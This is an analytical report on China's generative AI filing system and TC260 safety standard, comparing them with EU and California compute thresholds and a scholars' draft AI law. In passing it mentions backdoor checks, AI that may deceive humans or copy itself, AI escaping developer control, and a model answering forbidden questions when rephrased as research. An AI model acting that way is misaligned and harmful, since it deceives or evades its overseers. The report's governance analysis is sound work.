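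The 2025 standard builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), a 2024 technical document from TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft both texts, and DeepSeek joined them for the 2025 standard. The standard supports the filing duty and is mainly for services that meet the public-opinion test, which also triggers that duty.

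### The 31 risks

Both texts list 31 risks in the same five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
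| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses | 2 | Gross errors in medical information |

The first group largely repeats the content prohibitions in the Generative AI Measures. Only three of its eight entries are political in a narrow sense: those on subversion, on national security and the country's image, and on national unity and social stability.

Political content gets more weight in the tests than this count suggests. A company's list of blocked keywords must include at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but needs none for the other 14 risks. The main bank of test questions must include at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the rest.

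Bit Wise, the pseudonymous author of ChinaTalk's account of filing, concludes in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that political censorship is the standard's main priority. That conclusion was based on a May 2024 draft, but the final standard keeps the same weighting. Discrimination is a close second, with as many test questions per risk as political content.

### The numerical tests

A company first samples each source of training data, such as a website or an open dataset, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". This term covers the first four groups of risks. The company samples the data again after collecting it, applies the same 5% limit, and then filters everything before training.

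| Test | Minimum size or sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates | – |
| Main question bank | 2,000 questions, with monthly updates | – |
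| Answers to the main questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500, sample of 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500, sample of 300 | No more than 5% refused |

An answer to a main question is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The last two tests check that a model refuses some questions and answers others. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot that refused to discuss politics at all would fail. A specialised model can leave out subjects outside its field, but must then refuse questions about them.

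The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers are in the main text of the 2025 standard. The other figures in the table are in an appendix "for reference". TC260's 2024 document required the pass rates but only recommended sizes for the keyword list and question banks, so a company could fall short on size without affecting its overall result.

### An invented example

Suppose a company trains a general chatbot on 50 million documents. Its staff read 4,000 of them and find forbidden content in 120, a pass rate of 97%. Software checks 5 million and flags 75,000, a pass rate of 98.5%. Both rates are high enough for the training data to pass.

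The company then asks the model 1,000 questions from its main bank. Staff reject 70 answers, and software rejects 85 in a separate check of 1,000. The acceptance rates are 93% and 91.5%, so the model passes here too.

The chatbot also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, six more than required. But it fails because it refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15.

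The engineers retrain the model to refuse less. It now wrongly refuses only nine questions, but it correctly refuses 282, three short of the minimum, and fails again. On the third attempt, it correctly refuses 287 and wrongly refuses 13, and passes.

The 90% pass rate is an average across all the risks, with no separate mark for each. If the company's bank of 2,000 questions had the minimum 20 on privacy, the chatbot could give unacceptable answers to all of them and lose only about one percentage point.

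### What examines the model and what examines its answers

The tests with pass marks cover training data and the model's answers. The 90% test applies to the model's output before any other software filters or changes it, so a company shouldn't be able to pass by putting a strict filter over a model that would otherwise fail. The test still measures only the model's answers to a list of questions.

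A few requirements concern the model itself or how the company builds it. The company must:

- treat the safety of the output as a main measure of quality during training
- regularly audit the development framework and code for security flaws
- regularly check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave
- keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users

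The backdoor check is new in the 2025 standard and comes closest to examining the model's inner workings, but it is assessed by reading the company's technical plans and its records of past checks. No item requires anyone to measure how capable the model is.

The standard also covers the service around the model. Providers must screen what users type, employ staff to monitor the service and let users opt out of having their input used for training. If a model runs on a device such as a phone, the 2025 standard requires a module on the device that screens output against keywords and keeps safety logs.

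Bit Wise points out that the standard does not require red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into producing forbidden content. A model could refuse a direct question but answer it when a user rephrases it as academic research. The final version still relies on fixed banks of questions, although it also requires providers to watch for malicious input once the service is running. A separate Chinese standard on machine learning covers such attacks in more detail.

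### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Neither text includes a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or whether it could escape human control. One sentence in the 2024 document tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons. TC260 attached no test, threshold or reporting duty to it.

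The sentence does not appear in the general provisions of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), published four months earlier. By May 2024 the draft national standard no longer included it, as Bit Wise noticed, and the final text also omits it. Other Chinese standards and voluntary frameworks do address these risks.

A company could write questions about explosives or poisons under two of the 31 risks, "promotion of terrorism" and harm to another person's health, but it could also fill both categories without mentioning explosives or poisons. The cybersecurity items cover protecting the service from attackers, but not whether the model could help them.

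### Whether larger models face more tests

No requirement depends on a model's parameter count or training compute, but a few grow with other quantities. The company has to check 10% of its training data by software, so the amount it checks grows in proportion to the data. The number of monitoring staff must suit the scale of the service. A service that works in more languages or produces images as well as text needs questions for each language and type of output. Services for uses such as medical information, financial information and critical infrastructure need protection that matches the risk.

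Training compute depends partly on the amount of training data, so a larger training run often requires more checking, but the pass marks stay the same. If the invented company trained a second chatbot with a hundred times the compute, that chatbot would still need to refuse 285 out of 300 questions.

The 2024 document treats computing power as a matter of supply, requiring providers to assess the supply chain for their chips, software and computing power, focusing on whether supply would be continuous and stable. The 2025 standard drops this clause, along with a rule that a service built on another company's foundation model must use one that has completed filing. Bit Wise reports that some readers had taken this rule as a ban on foreign models such as Llama 3, while some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still use one after enough fine-tuning.

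### The review by local and national offices

A company starts by notifying the CAC office in its province and getting the filing form. It then carries out its own assessment and assembles its documents. The Guangzhou government lists the main ones:

- the completed filing form
- the safety assessment report
- the service agreement for users
- the privacy policy
- the rules for labelling training data
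- the list of blocked keywords
- the test questions

A company filing an AI service describes its training data and moderation methods and gives officials test accounts. Some accounts include the company's extra moderation and others do not, so officials can compare the service users will see with the less protected model behind it. Companies that only need to register an application do not have to submit a safety assessment report.

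The provincial office then tests the service before the national CAC conducts the second review. If the service fails at the provincial stage, the office tells the company what to change. A company that fails at the national stage must file again.

Practice has not always followed this outline. Some lawyers who spoke to ChinaTalk between April and June 2024 described provincial offices that ran their own tests, while others described offices that only forwarded documents. Some also said that the CAC had outsourced testing, but ChinaTalk could not identify the organisations involved. The lawyers agreed that the process kept changing and that content was the main concern.

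To test a model, officials ask it about political topics and President Xi Jinping, according to Euronews (2024), which relays reporting by the Financial Times. One company said its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed later after some guesswork. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, drawing on the same reporting, adds that the review covers training data and safety processes.

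The Guangzhou guide sets no time limit for any stage of this review, whereas ordinary algorithm filing has one. How long a large-model filing takes depends mostly on how many rounds of review the company needs, and according to ChinaTalk, some companies may be stuck repeating these rounds for a long time.

No reliable failure rate is available, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 large models had completed filing, according to ChinaTalk. The rest had not necessarily failed, since research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

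NetEase, a Chinese technology company cited by Bit Wise, says local offices often expect more than the published minimums. It recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions for the main bank instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to make the process sound demanding.

The Wall Street Journal reported still higher figures in July 2024. According to its report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. These figures came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, before the 2025 standard took effect. If they were typical, a company that met only the published minimums would have fallen far short.

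### Whether officials can check what companies submit

Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. The volume alone makes checking difficult. At the standard's minimum sizes, the 133 filings that the Cyberspace Administration of China announced for September and October 2026 would have included about 400,000 test questions and 1.3 million keywords in total.

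Training data are even harder to verify. The company draws the samples, checks them and reports the result. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies can train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators. Several Chinese lawyers also told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property are difficult to enforce. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

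A good score may also reflect preparation for the test. Agencies now coach companies through it, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It does not require the company to keep these questions out of the final assessment, so a model could score well on familiar questions and worse on new ones.

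The best reply to these doubts is that officials do not have to rely on the company's figures. They can use the test accounts to ask questions the company has never seen and to try the model without its extra moderation. This is a real check on the model's answers, which matter most for controlling content. It checks the training data much less well, because the answers seldom reveal where the company got its data or whether it had permission to use them.

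TC260's 2024 document also required that, if a company did its own assessment, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts sign the report. The 2025 standard doesn't include this rule, but companies still have to submit a report.

The CAC has looked for ways to reduce the workload. One lawyer told ChinaTalk in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up and considering full reviews only for high-risk models. That August, its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing for large models and improve the standards for sorting AI by type and grade.

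## DeepSeek under filing and under a compute threshold

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that publishes the weights (trained parameters) of its models, so anyone can download and run them. In China it has to file its public chatbot, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model behind it. DeepSeek-V3, the model that made the company widely known, falls well below the EU's compute threshold.

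### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek set out the figures in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula, with the active parameters, gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

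V3's training compute is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place V3 far above the EU threshold.

Pre-training took 2.664 million chip hours on Nvidia H800s, which DeepSeek prices at $2 an hour. At the same efficiency, a run would reach the EU threshold after about 8.1 million chip hours, or $16 million in rent. These figures exclude earlier research and trial runs.

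In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training the American models took 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP respectively, more than ten times V3's total. These estimates are rough because Epoch AI inferred them from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even if they were too high by that factor, both American models would still be above the EU line, while V3 is below it.

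### DeepSeek's entries in the registers

DeepSeek had two entries in the algorithm registry as of November 2025, according to Pi and colleagues. The first appeared in the June 2024 batch, half a year before V3 came out. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek, along with Baidu's Ernie Bot, among the services on the CAC's separate generative AI register by the end of March 2025. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* explains that the two registers run in parallel and partly overlap.

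DeepSeek had released more than two models by then, including V3, the reasoning model R1 and V3.2, so the two entries may reflect the company's roles more than its models. The filing procedure for deep synthesis algorithms distinguishes a service's provider from its technical supporter, according to Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*. DeepSeek both runs a chatbot and supplies its models to other companies. A compute threshold would instead require a separate estimate of training compute for each new model.

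One model can also lead to many filings and registrations by other organisations. In early 2025, government service systems in Guangdong and Jiangsu announced that they had connected to DeepSeek's models, and the three state telecom operators, Baidu and Tencent began working with DeepSeek. In *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a law firm's note on using such models, 李 and 徐 remind these adopters that whoever provides a service that meets the public-opinion test must file. Zhejiang University, which built its own assistant on V3, could probably rely on the exemption for non-public use if it restricted the assistant to staff and students.

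### Chinese models since V3

DeepSeek's largest model of 2026, V4-Pro, comes very close to the EU's training-compute threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro, and 13 billion and 32 trillion for the smaller V4-Flash. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports 32 billion and 15.5 trillion.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute | Share of the EU threshold |
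|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% |

V4-Pro's estimate is 3% below the threshold, but the Commission accepts an error of 30%. The formula also leaves out some of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. These figures alone are not enough to determine whether V4-Pro is above or below the threshold.

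A few months later DeepSeek needed less than half as much compute for a similar result. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new model's base version, before post-training, matches V4-Pro's in world knowledge, reasoning and coding, and does 5% to 10% better on tests the developers had held back. The model uses 8 billion parameters when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing, but the table assumes 16 billion throughout. If the company's own comparisons are right, a threshold set just above V4-Pro's training compute would be more than twice what the new model used, even though the two models are about equally capable.

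Moonshot AI's next model, by contrast, is probably above the EU threshold. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. With that many active parameters, K3 would cross the EU threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens, barely more than Moonshot used for K2. With as many tokens as V4-Pro, it would reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

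K3 may also use each operation more efficiently. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's account of the model, relays Moonshot's figure of a 2.5-fold efficiency gain over K2. By that figure, 10^25 operations used on K3 would achieve as much as 2.5 × 10^25 used on K2.

There is no firm current count of Chinese models above 10^25. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models worldwide, four of them Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Zhipu's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. The highest estimate among the four is 3.6 × 10^25, for GLM-4-Plus, well below California's threshold. K3 would probably be a fifth, and the real number is likely higher, since these companies have had more than a year to train successors.

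Outside estimates can also put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. When Epoch AI tested its method on models whose compute it already knew, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

### A small application on a filed model

Suppose a small travel company launches an app that plans walking holidays by sending each question to a large company's filed model and showing the answer. The travel company hasn't trained a model, so its own training compute is zero.

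A route planner would still have to register in China. It has little to do with public opinion, but the authorities read the public-opinion test broadly. Such registrations are now common. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules* (2025) counted 233 registered applications at the end of June 2025, and the total was about four times that in October 2026.

Under the EU and California rules, the duties for advanced models fall only on the company that made the model, and only if the model is large enough. Chinese officials learn from an app's registration who is using a model and for what, which they could not learn from a compute figure, but they learn very little about what the model can do.

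The case changes slightly if the travel company fine-tunes its own copy of an open model. Fine-tuning a model of V3's size on 100 million tokens of travel writing would take about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of V3's original training. That is too little to trigger any compute threshold. But the company might no longer be "directly calling" a filed model, and the local CAC office could ask for a full filing.

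### A very large model that never leaves its developer

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 20 times the estimate for V4-Pro, and lets only its own engineers use it. At V3's efficiency, the run would require about 160 million H800 hours. It would last nine years on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, or a little over two months on 100,000 chips. American export controls make it hard for a Chinese company to obtain that many chips, but the model's status under the filing rules would not depend on where the chips came from.

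The laboratory would not have to file, because the Generative AI Measures exempt uses that do not provide a service to the public. Its engineers could use the model to write software, look for security flaws or design the next model, and the CAC would not learn of the model through a filing. General laws on cybersecurity and data would still apply.

If the developer were subject to California's law, its duties would begin with the training run, even if it never released the model. The EU rule puts duties on the company that places a model on the EU market, so it might not apply to a developer that kept the model entirely to itself.

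The gap matters more if the laboratory has its large private model write training examples for a small public chatbot, then files only the chatbot. Officials would test the chatbot's answers and review its training data, but they would not assess what the private model could do. The EU's count for the chatbot would leave out the 2 × 10^26 operations that trained the private model. Of the three triggers, only California's would clearly cover the private model.

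Leaving out private models makes sense for a regulator concerned with what the public reads, because their answers reach nobody outside the company. It makes less sense for risks that don't depend on a public launch, such as theft of the weights or an AI system acting outside its developer's control.

### Open weights without a service

The Chinese filing rules do not settle whether a developer must file if it publishes a model's weights but runs no service of its own. As worded, they probably do not require it. Article 2 of the deep synthesis rules covers the use of such technology "to provide internet information services", and the Generative AI Measures likewise cover services to the mainland public. Published weights cannot serve users until someone runs the model.

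There are two arguments for requiring a developer who publishes weights to file. First, the deep synthesis rules also require technical supporters to file, and a regulator could argue that the developer is supporting every service that runs on the weights. Second, Pi and colleagues describe large-model filing as covering foundation models before or as they become available "to the public or to third-party developers", and publishing weights makes a model available to both. But a technical supporter normally supplies a particular service, often under a contract, whereas a developer who uploads weights may never learn who downloads them.

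The question rarely comes up for the largest developers, because they usually run a service as well. Moonshot AI, for example, launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights about a week later. A university laboratory that publishes a model without offering a chatbot is a better test of the rule, and the research exemption strengthens the case that such a laboratory does not have to file.

Anyone who then uses the weights to serve the Chinese public becomes a provider and has to file or register. The Guangzhou government allows registration for services that call a filed model "through an API or other means". If the original developer has already filed the model, running a downloaded copy could count as "other means", in which case registration would be enough. If nobody has filed it, the new provider has to do so. Chinese officials can therefore regulate public-facing services built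 on an open model, but not someone who runs a copy privately or abroad.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how much compute was used to train it, so it doesn't affect whether the model exceeds a compute threshold. V3 is below the EU threshold whether DeepSeek sells access or gives the model away, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is above it in both cases.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

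Post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip hours DeepSeek used to train V3, or about 0.2%. Developers have since put much more work into this stage. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. For K3, Moonshot AI trained nine such teacher models and created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated computing environments) for training and evaluation.

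The EU and California both count reinforcement learning toward their compute thresholds, and it could decide V4-Pro's status. In this kind of training, the model writes an answer, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and then learns from it, which takes the usual six. At eight operations in total, V4-Pro would cross the EU threshold after writing and learning from about 760 billion tokens, just over 2% of the number in its pre-training.

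The teacher models make the training compute harder to count. They could fall under the EU's exclusion for "parent" models, but a specialist that a developer builds only as a step towards the final model could also count as part of that model's training. With nine teachers, the choice of reading could change the total considerably.

A training-compute threshold also leaves out computation at the time of use, unless the developer later trains a model on the output. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better with more steps. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, when allowed to think longer, gets results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks, although its training took about a quarter of the compute. It still does worse on knowledge and on the hardest agentic tasks.

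Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the EU threshold may miss the real source of such abilities unless regulators read the phrase "cumulative compute used for its training" quite broadly. Caputo also expects the threshold to matter more than a legal presumption should, because it gives a small regulator a clear rule for where to look. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative, but only if it notices the model.

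Part of Caputo's case was that gains from ever larger pre-training runs seemed to be running out. K3 is evidence against this, since Moonshot AI argued that open models had fallen behind in pre-training and made its own much larger. Compute is still difficult to count, because developers can now improve a model both before and after the stage the threshold was designed to measure.

Filing avoids the counting problem because officials test the service in the form users will see, including any reasoning it does before it answers. But they look mainly for forbidden content, so a model that became much better at finding security flaws by thinking longer could still pass the same tests.

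### What each trigger catches and misses

The table assumes that each developer is otherwise subject to the law in question.

| Case | Filing in China | EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP | California threshold, 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot running on DeepSeek-V3 | Caught | Missed, unless the Commission designates the model | Missed |
| Public chatbot running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Caught | Too close to call; post-training could decide it | Missed |
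| Public chatbot running on Kimi K3 | Caught | Probably caught | Probably missed |
| Small public app that calls a filed model | Caught, through registration | App maker missed; model's maker caught if the model is large enough | App maker missed; model's maker caught if the model is large enough |
| Model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP used only by its developer | Missed | Possibly missed until the model reaches the EU market | Caught from the start of training |
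| Open weights published without a service | Probably missed; later public services caught | Depends on training compute | Depends on training compute |
| Small model that improves by thinking longer | Caught if the public can use it | Missed, unless the Commission designates the model | Missed |

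## The scholars' draft law that named compute

Chinese legal experts have considered using compute as a trigger for extra duties, and one group included it in a draft law. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a category called critical AI, which includes any foundation model that reaches "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". The draft is an academic proposal with no official status, and it gives no figure for any of the three factors.

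### Who wrote the draft

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, led the group of seven that wrote the draft. Five of the others also work at universities, and the sixth, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. An institute at East China University of Political Science and Law published the draft on its WeChat account on 16 March 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) lists it as proposed and not enacted.

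The draft is a complete statute of 96 articles covering state support for the industry, users' rights, companies' duties, supervision and liability. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe it in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* as one of two comprehensive proposals from academics, along with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft. They point out that experts helped shape China's Personal Information Protection Law, so a proposal like this can influence legislation even though it has no legal force.

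### Article 50

Article 50 defines critical AI as any of the following:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights and interests, such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models that reach "a certain level" of compute, parameters and use
- other cases that laws or administrative regulations specify

The first two branches depend on where people use a system and what it can do to them, so a small model that helps run a power grid could count as critical. Only the third depends on a model's size.

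It is unclear whether a model must reach the level in all three respects or in just one. CSET's English translation has "and", but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites the same translation with the words "in aspects such as compute, parameters, or scale of use". Chinese often lists nouns without a conjunction, so the choice of English conjunction can't settle the matter. "Such as" would also make the list open-ended, letting regulators add another measure, like test results.

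Suppose regulators set the levels at 10^25 FLOP, 100 billion parameters and 10 million monthly users. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on how the draft is interpreted.

| Model | Compute | Parameters | Users | If all three are needed | If one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 behind a chatbot with 20 million users | Below | Above | Above | Not critical | Critical |
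| Kimi K3 behind a chatbot with 20 million users | Probably above | Above | Above | Probably critical | Critical |
| A 3-billion-parameter model on 20 million phones | Below | Below | Above | Not critical | Critical |
| A trillion-parameter model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP that only its developer uses | Above | Above | Below | Not critical | Critical, unless it counts as research |

If a model has to pass all three tests, regulators can't classify it until it has attracted users, so they lose the early warning that a compute threshold gives. If passing one test is enough, a phone maker's small writing assistant becomes critical AI because many people own the phone.

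Heim and Koessler see some value in combining training compute with the number of users to ensure a filter catches the most widely used models. But they would leave user numbers out of any filter that has to work before deployment.

A third possibility is that officials would weigh the three factors together, without a fixed formula. Article 61 gives some support to this reading. Under it, the authorities would grade AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it could do, and would adjust the grading standards as technology changes. Those standards would presumably have included the missing numbers.

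The draft also doesn't define the factors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, would fall below the hypothetical parameter threshold if regulators counted only the parameters it uses for each token. The meaning of "compute" is even less clear, because the article doesn't specify training compute. Heim and Koessler interpret it as training compute, which makes sense because the word appears next to "parameters", but elsewhere the draft uses it for data centres and their capacity.

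Article 50 also does not cover fine-tuning or distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that building on an existing model can reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten, so a developer could keep a model well below a compute threshold it would otherwise have exceeded. If one factor were enough on its own, such a model could still count as critical once it had enough users.

Computer scientist Sara Hooker listed the draft alongside the American and European thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) recommends thresholds that move with each year's models instead of fixed ones, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone. The Chinese draft, with its three factors and adjustable grades, is closer to this recommendation than to the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although it includes no method for combining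 the factors.

### What critical AI would have to do

A compute level in this draft would lead a company into filing rather than replace filing. Under Article 62, the state identifies critical AI and announces the results. Under Article 53, the provider then has seven working days from receiving notice to register on a national AI supervision platform and complete the filing procedure. The authorities have 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material.

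The EU and California require a company to work out for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. Under the scholars' draft, the company could wait for an official notice. The authorities would then need to know how much compute the model had used, but no article requires developers to report that. Article 65 would let officials question a company and copy its records, but they would first need to know that the model existed.

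The same duties apply to all critical AI, whether a model qualifies by its compute or by its use in a power grid.

| Article | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Plan and build security measures together with the AI, and give priority to secure and trustworthy equipment | Developers and providers |
| 52 | Set up a security management body and publish the contact details of the person responsible | Developers and providers |
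| 53 | File within seven working days of official notice | Providers |
| 54 | Assess security risks at least once a year, correct problems and report to the authorities | Developers and providers |
| 55 | Monitor risks, disclose them to users and make effective human supervision possible | Developers and providers |
| 56 | Keep an emergency plan, and respond to and report security incidents | Developers and providers |
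| 57 | Report mergers, divisions and closures | Developers and providers |

Article 62 would also require the authorities to carry out regular assessments or safety certification, random inspections and tests, and emergency drills for providers. It would allow outside audits where necessary.

A developer may learn that its model is critical only after launching it, which makes some of these duties hard to meet. Article 51, for example, requires security measures from the planning stage. The filing duty falls on providers, defined in the draft as those who offer AI products and services, so a laboratory that kept a very large model to itself might have to carry out a yearly risk assessment but not file.

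Wang and colleagues emphasise that the draft requires no prior approval for critical AI, and that the extra duties begin only once the authorities have designated the AI as critical. This is accurate for Articles 50 to 57, but other articles set conditions for launching a product or service. Article 42 requires a security risk assessment before anyone offers an AI product or service, critical or not. Article 49 preserves any licence that laws or administrative regulations require. Article 53 also preserves other registration duties, so a public chatbot would probably still go through the existing filing procedure as well as the critical AI filing.

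The yearly assessment would not necessarily cover the dangers that compute thresholds elsewhere are meant to address. Article 42 requires a security risk assessment to cover bias and discrimination, effects on the public interest and individuals' rights, security risks, ethics review, and whether the safeguards are adequate. It doesn't mention help with weapons or cyberattacks, and Article 54 adds no subjects for critical AI.

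Article 77 is closer to addressing frontier risk, but it applies to developers of "general AI", which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields. Developers must make such AI safe through "value alignment" and other technical means, assess it regularly according to its risks and capabilities, and report the results. Many of today's chatbots could meet the definition, regardless of their training compute.

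Providers of critical AI would also face more legal risk. The provider of an ordinary AI service is liable for harm if it failed to meet its legal obligations, while a provider of critical AI is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault. For serious breaches by any company, the draft allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The maximum fine for failing to file under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms is 100,000 yuan.

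### Research and open models

Article 95 exempts scientific research and "free and open-source AI" from the entire law. The second exemption could matter a lot in China, where DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their largest models. If publishing weights free of charge meets the definition, the published model would not be critical AI, however much compute was used to train it. The draft doesn't settle whether the exemption also covers the developer's own chatbot running on the same weights.

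The research exclusion is narrower than it looks. Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, explained that it should protect university laboratories and other pure research, while the law should cover development aimed at a product if the product reaches a third party or the public. A model that a company uses only to write its own software fits neither description well, because it is more than research but nobody outside the company receives it. So even if one factor were enough under Article 50, the private model in the table might still fall outside the law.

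### Compute as a resource

Elsewhere, the draft treats compute as a resource China needs more of. Article 10 has the state build AI infrastructure and guide the supply of computing power. Article 15 adds a compute standards system and calls for "secure and trustworthy" hardware and software to protect the supply chain.

Article 16 goes into the most detail. It would have the state connect computing centres, explore a market in compute and run public platforms that small and medium-sized companies can use. To keep a computing centre running, the authorities could put another operator in charge if the existing one could no longer run it or serious risks arose. The draft contains no equivalent power to stop a training run for being too large.

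The draft treats compute as both a resource and a criterion for regulation. These uses are compatible, since a government can subsidise computing centres and still examine the largest models that companies train in them. But the draft devotes two full articles and parts of others to compute as a resource, and only one word in Article 50 to compute as a criterion.

### The drafters' reasons

Six of the seven drafters wrote about the proposed law two months later in a collection of short essays, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"; Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). None of the six explains why compute should be a criterion. They mention compute only as an ingredient of AI or a resource that companies need.

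Zhang Linghan's essay comes closest to an explanation. It describes the third branch of critical AI as foundation models that reach a certain level of capability, without mentioning compute or parameters. The group most likely used compute and parameters as rough signs of capability, much as the European Commission does, but the essay doesn't state this.

The stated purpose of the draft law's critical AI category is to limit strict duties to a few systems, so that ordinary developers would be freer to innovate. Zhang Linghan describes China as a leading country that is still catching up, and quotes Premier Li Qiang's remark that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity.

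Cheng Ying, the engineer from CAICT, makes a similar case from foreign examples. The EU places most of its duties on high-risk AI and on general-purpose models with systemic risk. The American executive order then in force, as Cheng reads it, required disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4. Cheng concludes that China should also supervise only certain systems, chosen by use, technical capability and number of users. Article 50 roughly follows these criteria, with use in its first two branches and capability and user numbers in the third. Cheng's comparison is the best evidence that foreign compute thresholds influenced the draft, although Cheng doesn't mention that the EU and American rules both relied on compute.

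The missing number also fits the group's view of how China should legislate. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024) ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), Zhang Linghan argues for a law of general provisions that the country refines step by step. Cheng also prefers broad clauses to detailed ones. A figure such as 10^25 FLOP would have been out of place in such a law, and regulators could have added it later.

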